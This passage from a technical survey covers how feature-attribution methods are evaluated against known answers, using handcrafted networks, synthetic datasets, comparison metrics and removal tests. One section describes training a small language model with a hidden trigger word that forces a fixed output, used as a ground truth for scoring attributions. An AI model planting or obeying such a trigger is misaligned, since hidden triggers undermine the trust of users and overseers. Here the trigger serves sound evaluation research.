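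The erratic channels also affected tests that alter pixels. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by their agreement with the reference, and again by their scores on insertion, the test that adds pixels in order of importance. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.42 without the erratic channels and 0.02 with them. For deletion, including the channels lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.47.

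Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, build smaller networks that each have one kind of behaviour, in the way programmers write unit tests to check one function at a time. In their conflicting-features test, each of ten numerical features has a switch that cancels its effect. A medical model might similarly treat a normal temperature as reassuring unless the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. For a feature $x$ with switch $c$ and network output $M$, the reference answer comes from setting the switch to zero first and the feature second:

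$$g_c=M(x,c)-M(x,0),\qquad g_x=M(x,0)-M(0,0).$$

If the feature would add 0.5 to the output but its switch is on, the output is 0. Without the switch it would be 0.5, so the reference gives 0.5 to the feature and −0.5 to the switch. Gradient-based methods give 0 to both, because the switch turns off the hidden unit that carries the feature, which makes the gradient zero. Their mean squared error was 0.175, compared with 0.055 for Shapley sampling, which averages over random orders of adding the features. Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary ReLU networks on the same data and scored explanations of them against the same reference.

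| Method | Error, handcrafted network | Error, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| LIME with lasso regression | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| LIME with plain linear regression | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's result to its linear model, which cannot represent the conflict. But the same regression would return exact Shapley values if it covered all roughly one million subsets of the 20 features, so a more likely cause is that KernelSHAP used too few samples.

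Another test exposed a fault in how Captum, a widely used library of attribution methods, implements DeepLIFT. In this test, some of a classifier's features add the same amount to every class score. Such features cannot affect the probabilities and should receive no credit, so the error is the mean squared attribution they receive. On the handcrafted network, six of the seven methods had an error of 0.000, while DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9. The original DeepLIFT paper advises explaining the scores before the softmax and then normalising the contributions across classes. Captum normalised them when the user asked for an explanation of the probabilities, but not when the user asked about the scores. Explaining the scores without normalisation reduced the error to 0.991, and adding the normalisation removed it. On the trained network, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so a test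 on trained networks alone would hardly have revealed the problem.

### Removing parts that the network has seen missing

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, let the network learn its own weights and then measure which parts of the picture it relies on. Their dataset has 50 species of cartoon bird. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, chosen from 2,592 possible combinations. Because a program draws the scenes, it can draw the same bird again without its beak, and whatever was behind the beak becomes visible. The reference importance of part $j$ is

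$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j),$$

where $f$ is the score of the class, $S_j$ is the part and $x\setminus S_j$ is the same scene without it.

Removing a part from an ordinary photograph would produce an input unlike those the network was trained on. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by randomly removing zero to five parts from half of the 50,000 training pictures. A bird without a beak may fit several species, and training then treats all of them as equally correct.

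Hesse and colleagues add up each attribution within each part and compare the resulting ranking of the parts with the reference. Their score is the rank correlation, rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no correlation. Gradient times input did little better than chance, scoring 0.55 on the convolutional network VGG16, 0.54 on ResNet-50 and 0.51 on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Integrated Gradients scored 0.67, 0.59 and 0.65 on the same networks. The highest score was 0.79, for RISE on the transformer. RISE covers random areas of the picture and credits each pixel according to the network's output when that pixel is visible. LIME has no score on this test because Hesse and colleagues read its output as a yes-or-no map. Their overall average still counts the missing scores as zeros, so LIME's average of about 0.3 means little.

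Most methods did much better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods rank parts unreliably, or that a single list of scores simplifies the network too much. Their reference scores also have the second problem because, as they acknowledge, removing one part at a time assumes that each part acts separately. Suppose a network recognises a species by its beak or its tail, either of which is enough, as in the function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,1)$. Removing one part changes nothing, so both get a reference importance of zero, although removing both would lower the output from 1 to 0. This could easily matter with only 50 species, since a few parts may be enough to identify a bird. BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the picture, comes close to satisfying the assumption by design, and it had the best overall average,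 0.90.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, apply the same rule to three other kinds of data. The first is silhouettes of the FunnyBirds, where three species had to go because they differed from others only in colour. The second is time series, which record the distance from the centre of a bird to each point on its outline, in up to 1,251 steps. To remove a wing from a series, they remove it from the picture and trace the outline again. The third is a table with three features between 0 and 1, in steps of one hundredth, and the label

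$$\tfrac12\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\big)+\tfrac14\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\big)+\tfrac18\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\big)>0.6.$$

Nothing in the table corresponds to removing a wing, so they lower the feature by one step instead.

A ResNet-50 classified the silhouettes with an $F_1$ of 0.89, and a small ReLU network reached 0.98 on the table. The model for the time series, which applies a linear classifier to features from random filters, reached only 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues rightly argue that low accuracy does not invalidate the reference, because the reference describes what the model does, including its mistakes. The scores below measure the overlap between the attribution and the reference after scaling each to sum to 1, so a perfect match scores 1.

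| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, two variants | – | 0.386 and 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

T-SHAP computes Shapley values for stretches of a time series, and LORE derives its scores from simple decision rules. KernelSHAP scores near zero on the time series, probably because it treats each of up to 1,251 steps as a separate feature. On the silhouettes, the scores of the three gradient-based methods varied from picture to picture by more than their average, so their small lead over the others means little. LIME ranks last on the silhouettes but first on a different metric.

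### Training in a trigger

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model, to learn one new behaviour and otherwise answer as before. They used pairs of prompts. For the ordinary prompt in each pair, the desired answer was the original model's own. For the same prompt with the rare word "Bumfuzzle" inserted, the desired answer was a single Chinese character. An attribution for that answer should point to the inserted word.

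Lee and colleagues made two versions of the model, and both gave the fixed answer to every test prompt that contained the trigger. The ordinary version still solved about half of a set of school mathematics problems, as the original model did. They trained the other version, which they call deterministic, more aggressively, and it solved only 8%. The attribution score is roughly the trigger's share of the positive attribution, so 1 is best.

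| Method | Ordinary version | Deterministic version |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns. In the first column, however, all the scores are close to zero, and the variation between prompts is larger than the average score for every method except Shapley sampling, where it is about equal to the average. Shapley sampling was also so slow that it was scored on 100 prompts instead of 1,000. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor result for Integrated Gradients to its straight-line path, because words are discrete and the points between one word and another don't correspond to any text.

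The methods may be correct despite their low scores in the first column. Removing a token and running the model again directly measures how much the output depends on that token, and by this measure the other words together had far more effect than the trigger. Training made the trigger enough to produce the fixed answer, but the other words could still influence how strongly the model preferred that answer. For the ordinary version, the trigger word is therefore only part of the model ground truth, and a test that treats it as the whole will penalise correct attributions.

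### When reference and method perform the same operation

The gradient's score of 0.980 on the table follows almost directly from the definition of the reference. Lowering feature $j$ by one hundredth changes the output by

$$g_j=f(x)-f\big(x-\tfrac{1}{100}e_j\big)\approx\tfrac{1}{100}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j},$$

where $e_j$ is 1 for feature $j$ and 0 for the others. The factor of one hundredth disappears when the scores are scaled to add up to 1, which leaves the gradient. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues chose the small step to avoid picking a baseline and to keep the inputs within the training data, and it does achieve both. But a reference of this kind cannot show that gradients explain better than Shapley values, which describe the change from a baseline.

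The two quantities can differ widely. At $(1,\,0.4,\,0.4)$, the sum of sines in the labelling rule is 0.72. The first feature contributes 0.5, or 69%, and without it the sum would fall below the threshold of 0.6. But the sine is flat at $x_1=1$, so lowering $x_1$ by one step hardly changes it, and the reference gives the first feature 1% of the importance, the second 66% and the third 33%. An attribution equal to the exact contributions relative to zero (69%, 20% and 10%) would score only 0.32. The trained network need not follow the sum of sines closely, but the two quantities differ in the same way wherever its output levels off.

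In XAI-Units, the bias comes from the order of removal. One of the other tests has a switch that changes a feature's weight, say from 1 to 3, and there Lee and colleagues set the feature to zero first and the switch second:

$$g_x=M(x,c)-M(0,c),\qquad g_c=M(0,c)-M(0,0).$$

With $x=1$ and the switch on, the output is 3. The reference attributes 3 to the feature and 0 to the switch, as does gradient times input. The exact Shapley values are 2 for the feature and 1 for the switch. The gradient-based methods therefore had an error of 0.000 on the handcrafted network, compared with 0.073 for Shapley sampling.

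If the conflicting-features test had used this order, the reference would have been 0 for both the feature and the switch, because changing the feature has no effect while its switch is on. The gradient-based methods, whose error was 0.175, would have been exactly right. With the order that Lee and colleagues used, even exact Shapley values are wrong. They give 0.25 and −0.25 where the reference has 0.5 and −0.5, so their squared error is a quarter of that of a method returning zeros. A quarter of 0.175 is 0.044, so most of the 0.055 error for Shapley sampling is due to the choice of reference and would remain with unlimited samples. The test does show that gradient-based methods do not reveal a conflict, which an auditor may well want to know about, but the sizes of the errors depend on the choice of order, and neither order is more correct.

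Removal had a similar advantage in the trigger test. Removing the trigger turns one prompt of a training pair into the other, so the method repeats the comparison the model was trained on. Removing any other word leaves the trigger in place, and the deterministic version's answer stays the same. Shapley sampling also removes many words at once, including the trigger, and measures how the remaining words affect the probability of the fixed answer. Those effects can be real, but the test counts them as errors.

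In FunnyBirds, the advantage is less clear. RISE, which hides parts of the picture as the reference does, scored best on the vision transformer. But Grad-CAM, which hides nothing, scored slightly higher than RISE on VGG16 (0.75 against 0.73), and Integrated Gradients scored higher than RISE on ResNet-50.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, proposes an attribution method together with a benchmark on which it does well. The method computes the gradient $g_i$ of the network at each of $n$ training examples and combines them in the matrix

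$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top}.$$

It keeps only the strongest directions of this matrix, written $M_K$, and uses them to filter the gradient $g$ at the input under study. Each feature's score is gradient times input with the filtered gradient, $(x_j-x'_j)(M_Kg)_j$, where $x'$ is the average training input. The benchmark has three tasks, each with 20 features, of which only five or six affect the label. On the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam's reference is also gradient times input, but it uses the gradient of the rule that generated the labels.

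The new method had the highest rank correlation with the reference on all three tasks. On the two nonlinear tasks it scored 0.516 and 0.534, compared with 0.511 and 0.466 for SHAP. Sharing a formula with the reference is not enough to score well, since plain gradient times input also shares it but scored only 0.400 and 0.431. The reference applies the formula to the rule, while the attribution applies it to the network, so the reference is a ground truth about the data, not the network.

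The filter probably helps by moving the explanation closer to the rule, which may not bring it closer to the network's reasoning. Katakam added random noise when generating the labels, yet the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so they had learned more than the rule. They may well have used some of the irrelevant features to memorise individual examples. If so, gradient times input would be right to credit those features, and the filter would hide a real defect in the network. Katakam scores only correctly classified inputs to reduce the mismatch between the rule and the network, but a network can classify an input correctly and still use irrelevant features. Katakam also removed highly ranked features from two real datasets and retrained the networks. The five methods gave nearly the same results, and the new method came last on one dataset.

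### From handcrafted networks to trained ones

Lee and colleagues say that results on handcrafted networks may not carry over to trained ones, and their own results support this. On conflicting features, Integrated Gradients was far behind Shapley sampling on the handcrafted network but slightly ahead of it on the trained one. They suggest that a trained network spreads the conflict over many units, so some gradient remains. In another test, a feature matters when its value is zero, but gradient times input always gives such a feature a score of zero. The method's error was 11.9 on the handcrafted network and 0.95 on the trained one, probably because some of the handcrafted weights are extremely large.

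These comparisons are imperfect, since the trained networks followed the intended rules only approximately and their reference answers may be slightly wrong. A further test measures how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly, so it needs no reference answer. Attributions were less stable on the trained networks than on the handcrafted ones. Instability rose from 1.9 to 96.6 for gradient times input and from 1.9 to 17.9 for Integrated Gradients. Handcrafted networks can therefore make a method look better or worse than it would on a trained network.

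In AttributionLab's colour detectors, the function $I_N$ is tent-shaped, rising from 0 at $N-1$ to 1 at $N$ and falling back to 0 at $N+1$. Every pixel of a patch colour lies exactly on the tips of three such tents, where the slope is 1 on one side and −1 on the other, so the gradient there depends on how the software defines the slope of ReLU at zero. In a trained network, data would almost never fall exactly on such a point. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and for support they show that DeepSHAP also gives opposite signs to similar neighbouring pixels in a trained VGG16. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody knows the correct signs for VGG16.

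A failure is more informative if it recurs in networks that are built differently. In *BEAM*, Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) designed convolutional networks and vision transformers by hand, and they also found that explanation methods differed in how well they explained positive and negative contributions. Some methods highlighted every instance of a concept when only some instances affected the output, and some did not show that the network had chosen a class because a feature was absent. For language models, researchers can compile a known program into the weights of a transformer.

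Even among trained networks, an explanation method's score on one is a poor guide to its score on another. In FunnyBirds, Grad-CAM's ranking score was 0.75 on VGG16 and 0.55 on ResNet-50, though both had learned the same birds almost perfectly. Training the same architecture twice made less difference, changing the overall average by at most 0.039 in the cases Hesse and colleagues checked.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) applies the removal of parts to real photographs. It divides each ImageNet picture into a grid, usually of 16 patches, and fine-tunes the network on complete pictures and on pictures with one patch deleted, giving the complete picture as much weight as all 16 altered ones together. A picture with a missing patch is then no longer an unfamiliar input, so the drop in the score can serve as the reference. However, fine-tuning may change which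 patches the network relies on, so the measurements may not hold for the original network, which is a problem if that network is already in use and has to be explained.

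## Which metric should compare an explanation with a known answer?

On the bird silhouettes, LIME came last on one metric and first on another, although both used the same reference answers. Metrics can disagree this much because each one leaves out something different, as an example with four features shows. Suppose the correct explanation is $(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1,\,0)$, so the fourth feature is irrelevant. Explanation A is $(0.4,\,0.35,\,0.25,\,0)$ and explanation B is $(0.55,\,0.15,\,0.1,\,0.2)$. The last column of the table gives the scores for a uniform explanation, which assigns 0.25 to every feature and therefore contains no information.

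| Metric | A | B | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 distance (lower is better) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Squared error (lower is better) | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.21 |
| SIM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1 | 0.4 | undefined |
| Overlap of the top two features | 1 | 1/2 | depends on tie-breaking |
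| AUC, relevant against irrelevant | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Share of attribution on relevant features | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

B is better for someone who wants to know how much the first feature contributed, since it is off by 0.05 and A is off by 0.2. A is better for someone who wants to know which features the network used.

### Comparing the values

For a reference $g$ and an explanation $e$, the L1 distance is $\sum_i|e_i-g_i|$ and the squared error is $\sum_i(e_i-g_i)^2$. Both ignore which features the errors fall on. A and B have the same three errors (0.05, 0.15 and 0.2) on different features, so they get the same score on each metric.

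Both distances depend on scale. If a program returns double the true weights, its L1 distance from the truth in the example is 1, and a test of exactness should penalize this error. Cosine similarity would still be 1, its maximum, because it compares only directions. Pearson correlation is also unaffected by the doubling. Because it first subtracts the mean from each list, adding a constant to every score doesn't change it either.

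SIM scales both lists to sum to 1 and adds up the smaller of the two values for each feature. For any two numbers, $\min(a,b)=\tfrac12(a+b-|a-b|)$, so for non-negative scores

$$\mathrm{SIM}=\sum_i\min(e_i,g_i)=\tfrac12\Big(1+1-\sum_i|e_i-g_i|\Big)=1-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{L1}.$$

In *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017) state this identity for maps that predict where people look in a picture. Reporting SIM next to the L1 distance of the same normalised scores therefore adds no information. The formula for SIM doesn't use pixel positions, so shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way leaves SIM unchanged. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues nevertheless describe SIM as preserving spatial structure.

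The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i g_i\ln(g_i/e_i)$, mainly penalises scores that are too low. B halves the second feature's share, which accounts for 0.21 of B's total divergence of 0.26. The 0.2 that B gives to the irrelevant feature adds nothing directly, because $g_4=0$. It increases the divergence only by leaving less for the other features.

If a relevant feature gets a score of zero, the divergence is infinite, so programs add a small constant to the scores, and the choice of constant affects the result. A feature with a true share of 0.1 and a score of 0 adds about 3.4 to the divergence with a constant of $2.2\times10^{-16}$, and about 1.4 with $10^{-7}$. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) started from correct maps of where people looked and set a random quarter of the salient pixels to zero. SIM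 fell from 1 to 0.78, but KL divergence rose from 0 to 2.55, which is worse than the 2.09 of a uniform map. Under KL divergence, a sparse explanation that is mostly right can therefore rank below one that contains no information.

### Comparing the order

Spearman's rank correlation replaces the scores with ranks. Without ties it equals

$$1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a feature's two ranks. B places the fourth feature two ranks too high and the second and third one rank too low, so its correlation is $1-36/60=0.4$. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) uses a simpler measure, the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order, which is 4 out of 6 for B. Rank metrics ignore amounts, so the scores $(0.97,\,0.02,\,0.01,\,0)$ would get full marks.

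Zeros cause trouble here too, because irrelevant features have no true order. Suppose three of ten features are relevant, and an explanation orders these three correctly but gives the other seven slightly different scores of around $10^{-9}$. Kendall's $\tau_b$, a rank correlation that corrects for ties and that *MCIR* (2026) uses to compare two versions of an importance score, is

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(P-T_g)(P-T_e)}}.$$

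$C$ counts the pairs in the same order in both lists, $D$ counts those in opposite order, $P$ counts all pairs, and $T_g$ and $T_e$ count the tied pairs in each list. Of the 45 pairs, 21 are tied in the reference and the other 24 are in the right order, so $\tau_b=24/\sqrt{24\cdot45}=0.73$. Rounding the scores to a stated precision before ranking them raises $\tau_b$ to 1.

Many benchmarks compare only the top $k$ features. The overlap is the share of the reference's top $k$ that also appears in the explanation's top $k$. It depends on $k$. For example, B scores 1, 1/2 and 2/3 for $k=1$, 2 and 3. If fewer than $k$ features have a non-zero score, the software fills the remaining places with zero-scored features, often in the order in which it stores them.

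Features are usually ranked by the absolute values of their scores. In an example from *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), the scores are $(0.1,\,-0.9,\,0.3,\,-0.2)$ and the second feature ranks first. Reversing every sign would leave this ranking unchanged, although each feature would appear to push the output the other way. *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark library, therefore also reports sign agreement, which counts a top feature shared by the explanation and the known answer only if its sign is the same in both.

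### Comparing with a set or a region

Many references only mark which features are relevant, as the tetromino masks do. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is then the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counting as half. In B, only one of the three relevant features scores above the irrelevant one, so its AUC is 1/3.

AUC can be high for a poor explanation when relevant features are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pixels are relevant, and an explanation ranks 100 irrelevant pixels first and all the relevant ones next. Its AUC is 0.99, but its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which depends on how many of the highest-ranked pixels are relevant, is only about 0.31. *xaitimesynth*, a software package by Baer (2026), computes both metrics for time series and can adjust them for the share of relevant points.

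*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 metrics on a related task, scoring verbal descriptions of what activates a single neuron. It checked whether each metric scores a description lower than the correct one when it is too narrow, and when it is too broad. AUPRC, intersection over union, F1, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation passed both checks, while AUC and recall did not. Recall, for instance, gives the overly broad description "animal" a perfect score for a neuron that responds to pets. The example with 100 relevant pixels shows that AUC can also be too lenient for attributions, although they are a different kind of explanation.

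Arras and colleagues introduced two scores for comparing an attribution with a known region. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the region. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the $K$ pixels with the highest attribution that fall inside it, where $K$ is the region's size. An explanation that marks only one pixel has a perfect mass accuracy if that pixel is inside the region. This suits XAI-TRIS, where Clark and colleagues accept partial explanations, but mass accuracy can't show whether an explanation missed part of the region.

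Intersection over union (IoU) does penalise omissions. It selects all features that score above a threshold, then divides the number that are both selected and relevant by the number that are selected or relevant. Arras and colleagues argue that it gives higher scores to explanations that cover the whole object, even if the network relies on one part. The result also depends on the threshold. B scores 3/4 at a threshold of 0.05, 1/2 at 0.12 and 1/3 at 0.3. The pointing game tests only whether the highest-scoring pixel lies in the relevant region. A and B pass, and a program that always points to the centre also passes on many ordinary photographs.

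A mask doesn't show how much each feature contributes, so it is a poor reference for metrics that compare values. Scaled to sum to 1, the mask in the example is $(1/3,\,1/3,\,1/3,\,0)$. The true attribution has a SIM of only 0.73 with this scaled mask, while an attribution spread evenly over the three relevant features scores 1.

### Near misses

All the metrics so far penalise a score on the neighbouring pixel as much as one on the far side of the picture. Earth mover's distance measures the least work needed to turn one map into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. If the four features stand in a row, one step apart, the distance is 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B. If the fourth feature stands between the first and the second, the distances change to 0.55 and 0.20, so B becomes the closer match. The metric therefore makes sense for pixels or time steps but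 not for the columns of a loan application, which have no natural layout.

Clark and colleagues turn the distance into a score by dividing it by the picture's diagonal and subtracting the result from 1. In a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, an explanation that marks the correct shape 8 pixels to one side of its true position still scores 0.91. The score also penalises some errors more than others. Of the four kinds of explanation they compared, the one that marked only the shape's outline scored worst, although a network could well recognise a shape by its edges.

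### Negative scores

SIM, KL divergence and earth mover's distance need non-negative scores, so the result depends on how the researcher removes negative scores. For the attribution $(0.6,\,-0.3,\,0.1,\,0)$ and the same reference as before, SIM is 1 if the researcher takes absolute values, 0.70 if they set negative scores to zero, and 0.66 if they subtract the lowest score from all of them. The subtraction also gives the irrelevant feature a positive score.

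The share of attribution inside a region can exceed 1. If the scores add up to 5 inside the region and −4 outside it, the total is 1 and the share is 5. When the sign matters, comparing the positive and negative parts separately is safer.

### Why LIME came both first and last

In the silhouette experiment of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, LIME had the lowest SIM of six methods (0.293) but the highest AUC (0.932) and the best KL divergence (1.217). DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients shared the highest SIM (0.380), with AUCs of 0.555 and 0.510.

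A small example reproduces this reversal. Suppose the true attribution is $(0.9,\,0.05,\,0.05,\,0)$. An explanation that spreads its score evenly over the three relevant features has a SIM of 0.43 and an AUC of 1, while the explanation $(0.9,\,0,\,0,\,0.1)$ has a SIM of 0.9 and an AUC of 1/3. LIME resembles the even spread. It scored whole segments of the picture, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that the segmentation separated the bird from the background. LIME therefore found the bird but not the parts that mattered most. Finding the bird is easy in a silhouette. The picture itself, used as an attribution, would probably have an AUC close to LIME's.

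Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the low AUCs of the gradient-based methods to their metric, AUC-Borji, which they say penalises maps that favour the centre. According to Bylinskii and colleagues, it is a different version, shuffled AUC, that penalises such maps. Shuffled AUC takes its comparison pixels from places where people looked in other pictures, which are mostly central, whereas AUC-Borji draws them evenly from the whole picture. In Bylinskii and colleagues' data, a map that always marked the centre scored 0.78 on ordinary AUC and 0.51 on shuffled AUC.

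For Integrated Gradients, the sign of the scores is the likelier cause. With a black baseline, black background pixels score exactly zero, while the bird's pixels can score positive or negative. If half of the bird's pixels are negative, that half ranks below the background and the AUC is about 0.5. Taking absolute values would bring it close to 1. The published settings list absolute values for the plain gradient but not for Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT.

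### Chance, spread and tolerance

A score means little without the score of an uninformative explanation. An uninformative explanation always has an AUC of 0.5, but its SIM depends on the reference. Its SIM is 0.6 in the four-feature example and averaged 0.33 in the eye-tracking data of Bylinskii and colleagues. Bylinskii and colleagues express a drop in score as a percentage of the gap between the best achievable score and chance, so 0% is best and 100% is no better than chance. For A and B the drop is 50%, because their SIM of 0.8 is halfway between 1 and 0.6. B's share of attribution on relevant features is 0.8, only slightly above the 0.75 of a uniform explanation. XAI-TRIS makes the test stricter by also scoring edge filters, random numbers and the picture itself. The silhouette experiment included no such baseline, so it is hard to tell how bad a SIM of 0.293 is.

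The spread over inputs needs to appear next to the average. DeepLIFT's SIM averaged 0.380 across pictures with a standard deviation of 0.429, so many scores were close to 0 or 1. If the experiment used the 470 validation pictures, the standard error of the average is only about 0.02, so DeepLIFT's lead over LIME is probably real for this network, even though LIME may do better on many single pictures. The spread can also reveal mistakes. The published standard deviation for KernelSHAP's SIM is 1.210, but scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.342 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.47. KernelSHAP's KL divergence also has a published standard deviation of 1.210, so the SIM value is probably a copying error.

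Testing on more images does not reveal how much the result would change with another network. Clark and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and reported medians and quartiles, which suit skewed scores better than averages do. Reporting variation between inputs separately from variation between training seeds would be clearer still.

The choice of inputs also matters. DFKI's catalogue repeats advice to score only inputs that the model classifies correctly and confidently. This is sensible when the reference comes from the data, but if it comes from the network itself, following the advice excludes mistakes that an auditor may want explained.

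A claim of exactness also needs a numerical tolerance, because computers round. One can require for every feature that

$$|e_i-g_i|\le t_{\mathrm{abs}}+t_{\mathrm{rel}}\,|g_i|.$$

The relative tolerance $t_{\mathrm{rel}}$ allows larger errors on larger weights, and the absolute tolerance $t_{\mathrm{abs}}$ allows small errors on weights whose true value is zero. For numbers stored to about seven significant digits, setting both to $10^{-6}$ would be strict. An L1 distance alone, as in the OpenAPI study, is hard to judge because it grows with the number of features. If each of 784 pixels has an error of $10^{-6}$, the L1 distance is almost $10^{-3}$, while the largest single error is still $10^{-6}$.

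The table matches each claim to a suitable metric, a point of comparison and the errors that the metric would miss.

| Claim | Metric | Compare with | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are numerically exact | Largest error and L1 distance, with signs and before any scaling | The stated tolerance | A correctly computed quantity that does not answer the user's question |
| The ranking is correct | Spearman correlation, or $\tau_b$ if there are ties | 0, the average for random orders | Wrong amounts, and wrong signs if the ranking uses absolute values |
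| The set of features is correct | Top-$k$ overlap with $k$ fixed in advance, or AUPRC | $k/n$ for the overlap; the share of relevant features for AUPRC | Wrong amounts and signs |
| The location is correct | Share of attribution inside the region, with earth mover's distance for near misses | A uniform map, an edge filter and the input itself | Wrong amounts within the region |

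## What can be tested on real data, where no answer is known?

Real data, such as a bank's loan applications, does not come with a list of the features that a network uses. For a piecewise linear network, one can still compute such a list, because the network has exact weights for every input, real or synthetic. These weights can serve as the known answer when testing methods that use only the network's outputs, as in the OpenAPI experiments. Shapley values and logical guarantees also provide exact references for small problems. All other tests on real data are indirect, and most of them remove features and measure the effect.

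### Answers that can still be computed

With $n$ features, the Shapley formula needs the network's output for $2^n$ subsets. A wine described by 11 measured properties has 2,048 subsets, which a small network can evaluate in well under a minute. Enumerating every subset works up to about 20 features, and the bounding algorithm of Boetius and colleagues sometimes handles more. Sarpong and Commey list three value functions. Two of them, which replace missing features with a fixed baseline or with values from a reference dataset, give exact answers on real data. The third, the conditional version, gives only estimates even after full enumeration, because nobody knows the true distribution of real features.

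A logical check tests whether a set of features fixes the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Suppose a network approves a loan if its score, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, exceeds 0.5, and both features range from 0 to 4. It refuses the applicant $(0.2,\,3)$, and would do so for any value of $x_2$ as long as $x_1$ is 0.2, so $x_1$ alone fixes the refusal. $x_2$ alone does not fix it, because an applicant with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$ would get the loan. The exact Shapley values of the score with a zero baseline are 0.1 for both features, so they do not show this difference.

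For a ReLU network, a program can run this check region by region, looking for an input that has the same values on the chosen features but gets a different class. Within each region the scores and borders are linear, so each search is a linear program, and the check gives a yes or no answer. But even small networks can have millions of regions, so a naive check could need millions of linear programs for one applicant. The guarantee also covers combinations of values that no applicant could have, so a set of features may fail only because of an impossible person with no income and a large mortgage payment.

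### Scoring an explanation by removal

Removal tests work on networks of any size. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced deletion and insertion, the most popular ones for images. Let $x_{-q}$ be the picture after replacing the fraction $q$ of its pixels that the explanation ranks highest, and let $x_{+q}$ be the picture in which only those pixels remain. With $p_c$ for the probability of the predicted class and $Q$ for the fractions tested, the areas under the two curves are approximately

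$$\mathrm{Deletion}=\frac1{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}p_c(x_{-q}),\qquad \mathrm{Insertion}=\frac1{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}p_c(x_{+q}).$$

Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better for insertion.

Research on text often uses a selected set of words $r$ instead of a full ranking. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of text datasets with metrics for explanations, uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

$$\mathrm{comp}=p_c(x)-p_c(x\setminus r),\qquad \mathrm{suff}=p_c(x)-p_c(r).$$

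Here $x\setminus r$ is the text without the selected words and $r$ is those words alone, so a good selection has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency value near zero. For the function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, selecting only $x_1$ gives the best possible sufficiency, because $x_1$ alone keeps the output at 1, but the worst comprehensiveness, because $x_2$ alone does too. The minimum function gave the opposite result.

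All four scores depend only on the network's outputs. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that the network may reach a high probability for an altered picture through a different internal computation from the one it used on the original. To study this, the paper optimises attributions directly for the insertion curve and then examines the hidden layers. An excellent insertion score shows that the chosen pixels can produce the class, but not that they produced it in the full picture.

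### Infidelity, and why exact weights can fail it

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features. Infidelity also uses the amounts. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it for an explanation $\Phi$ and a random change $I$ to the input as

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

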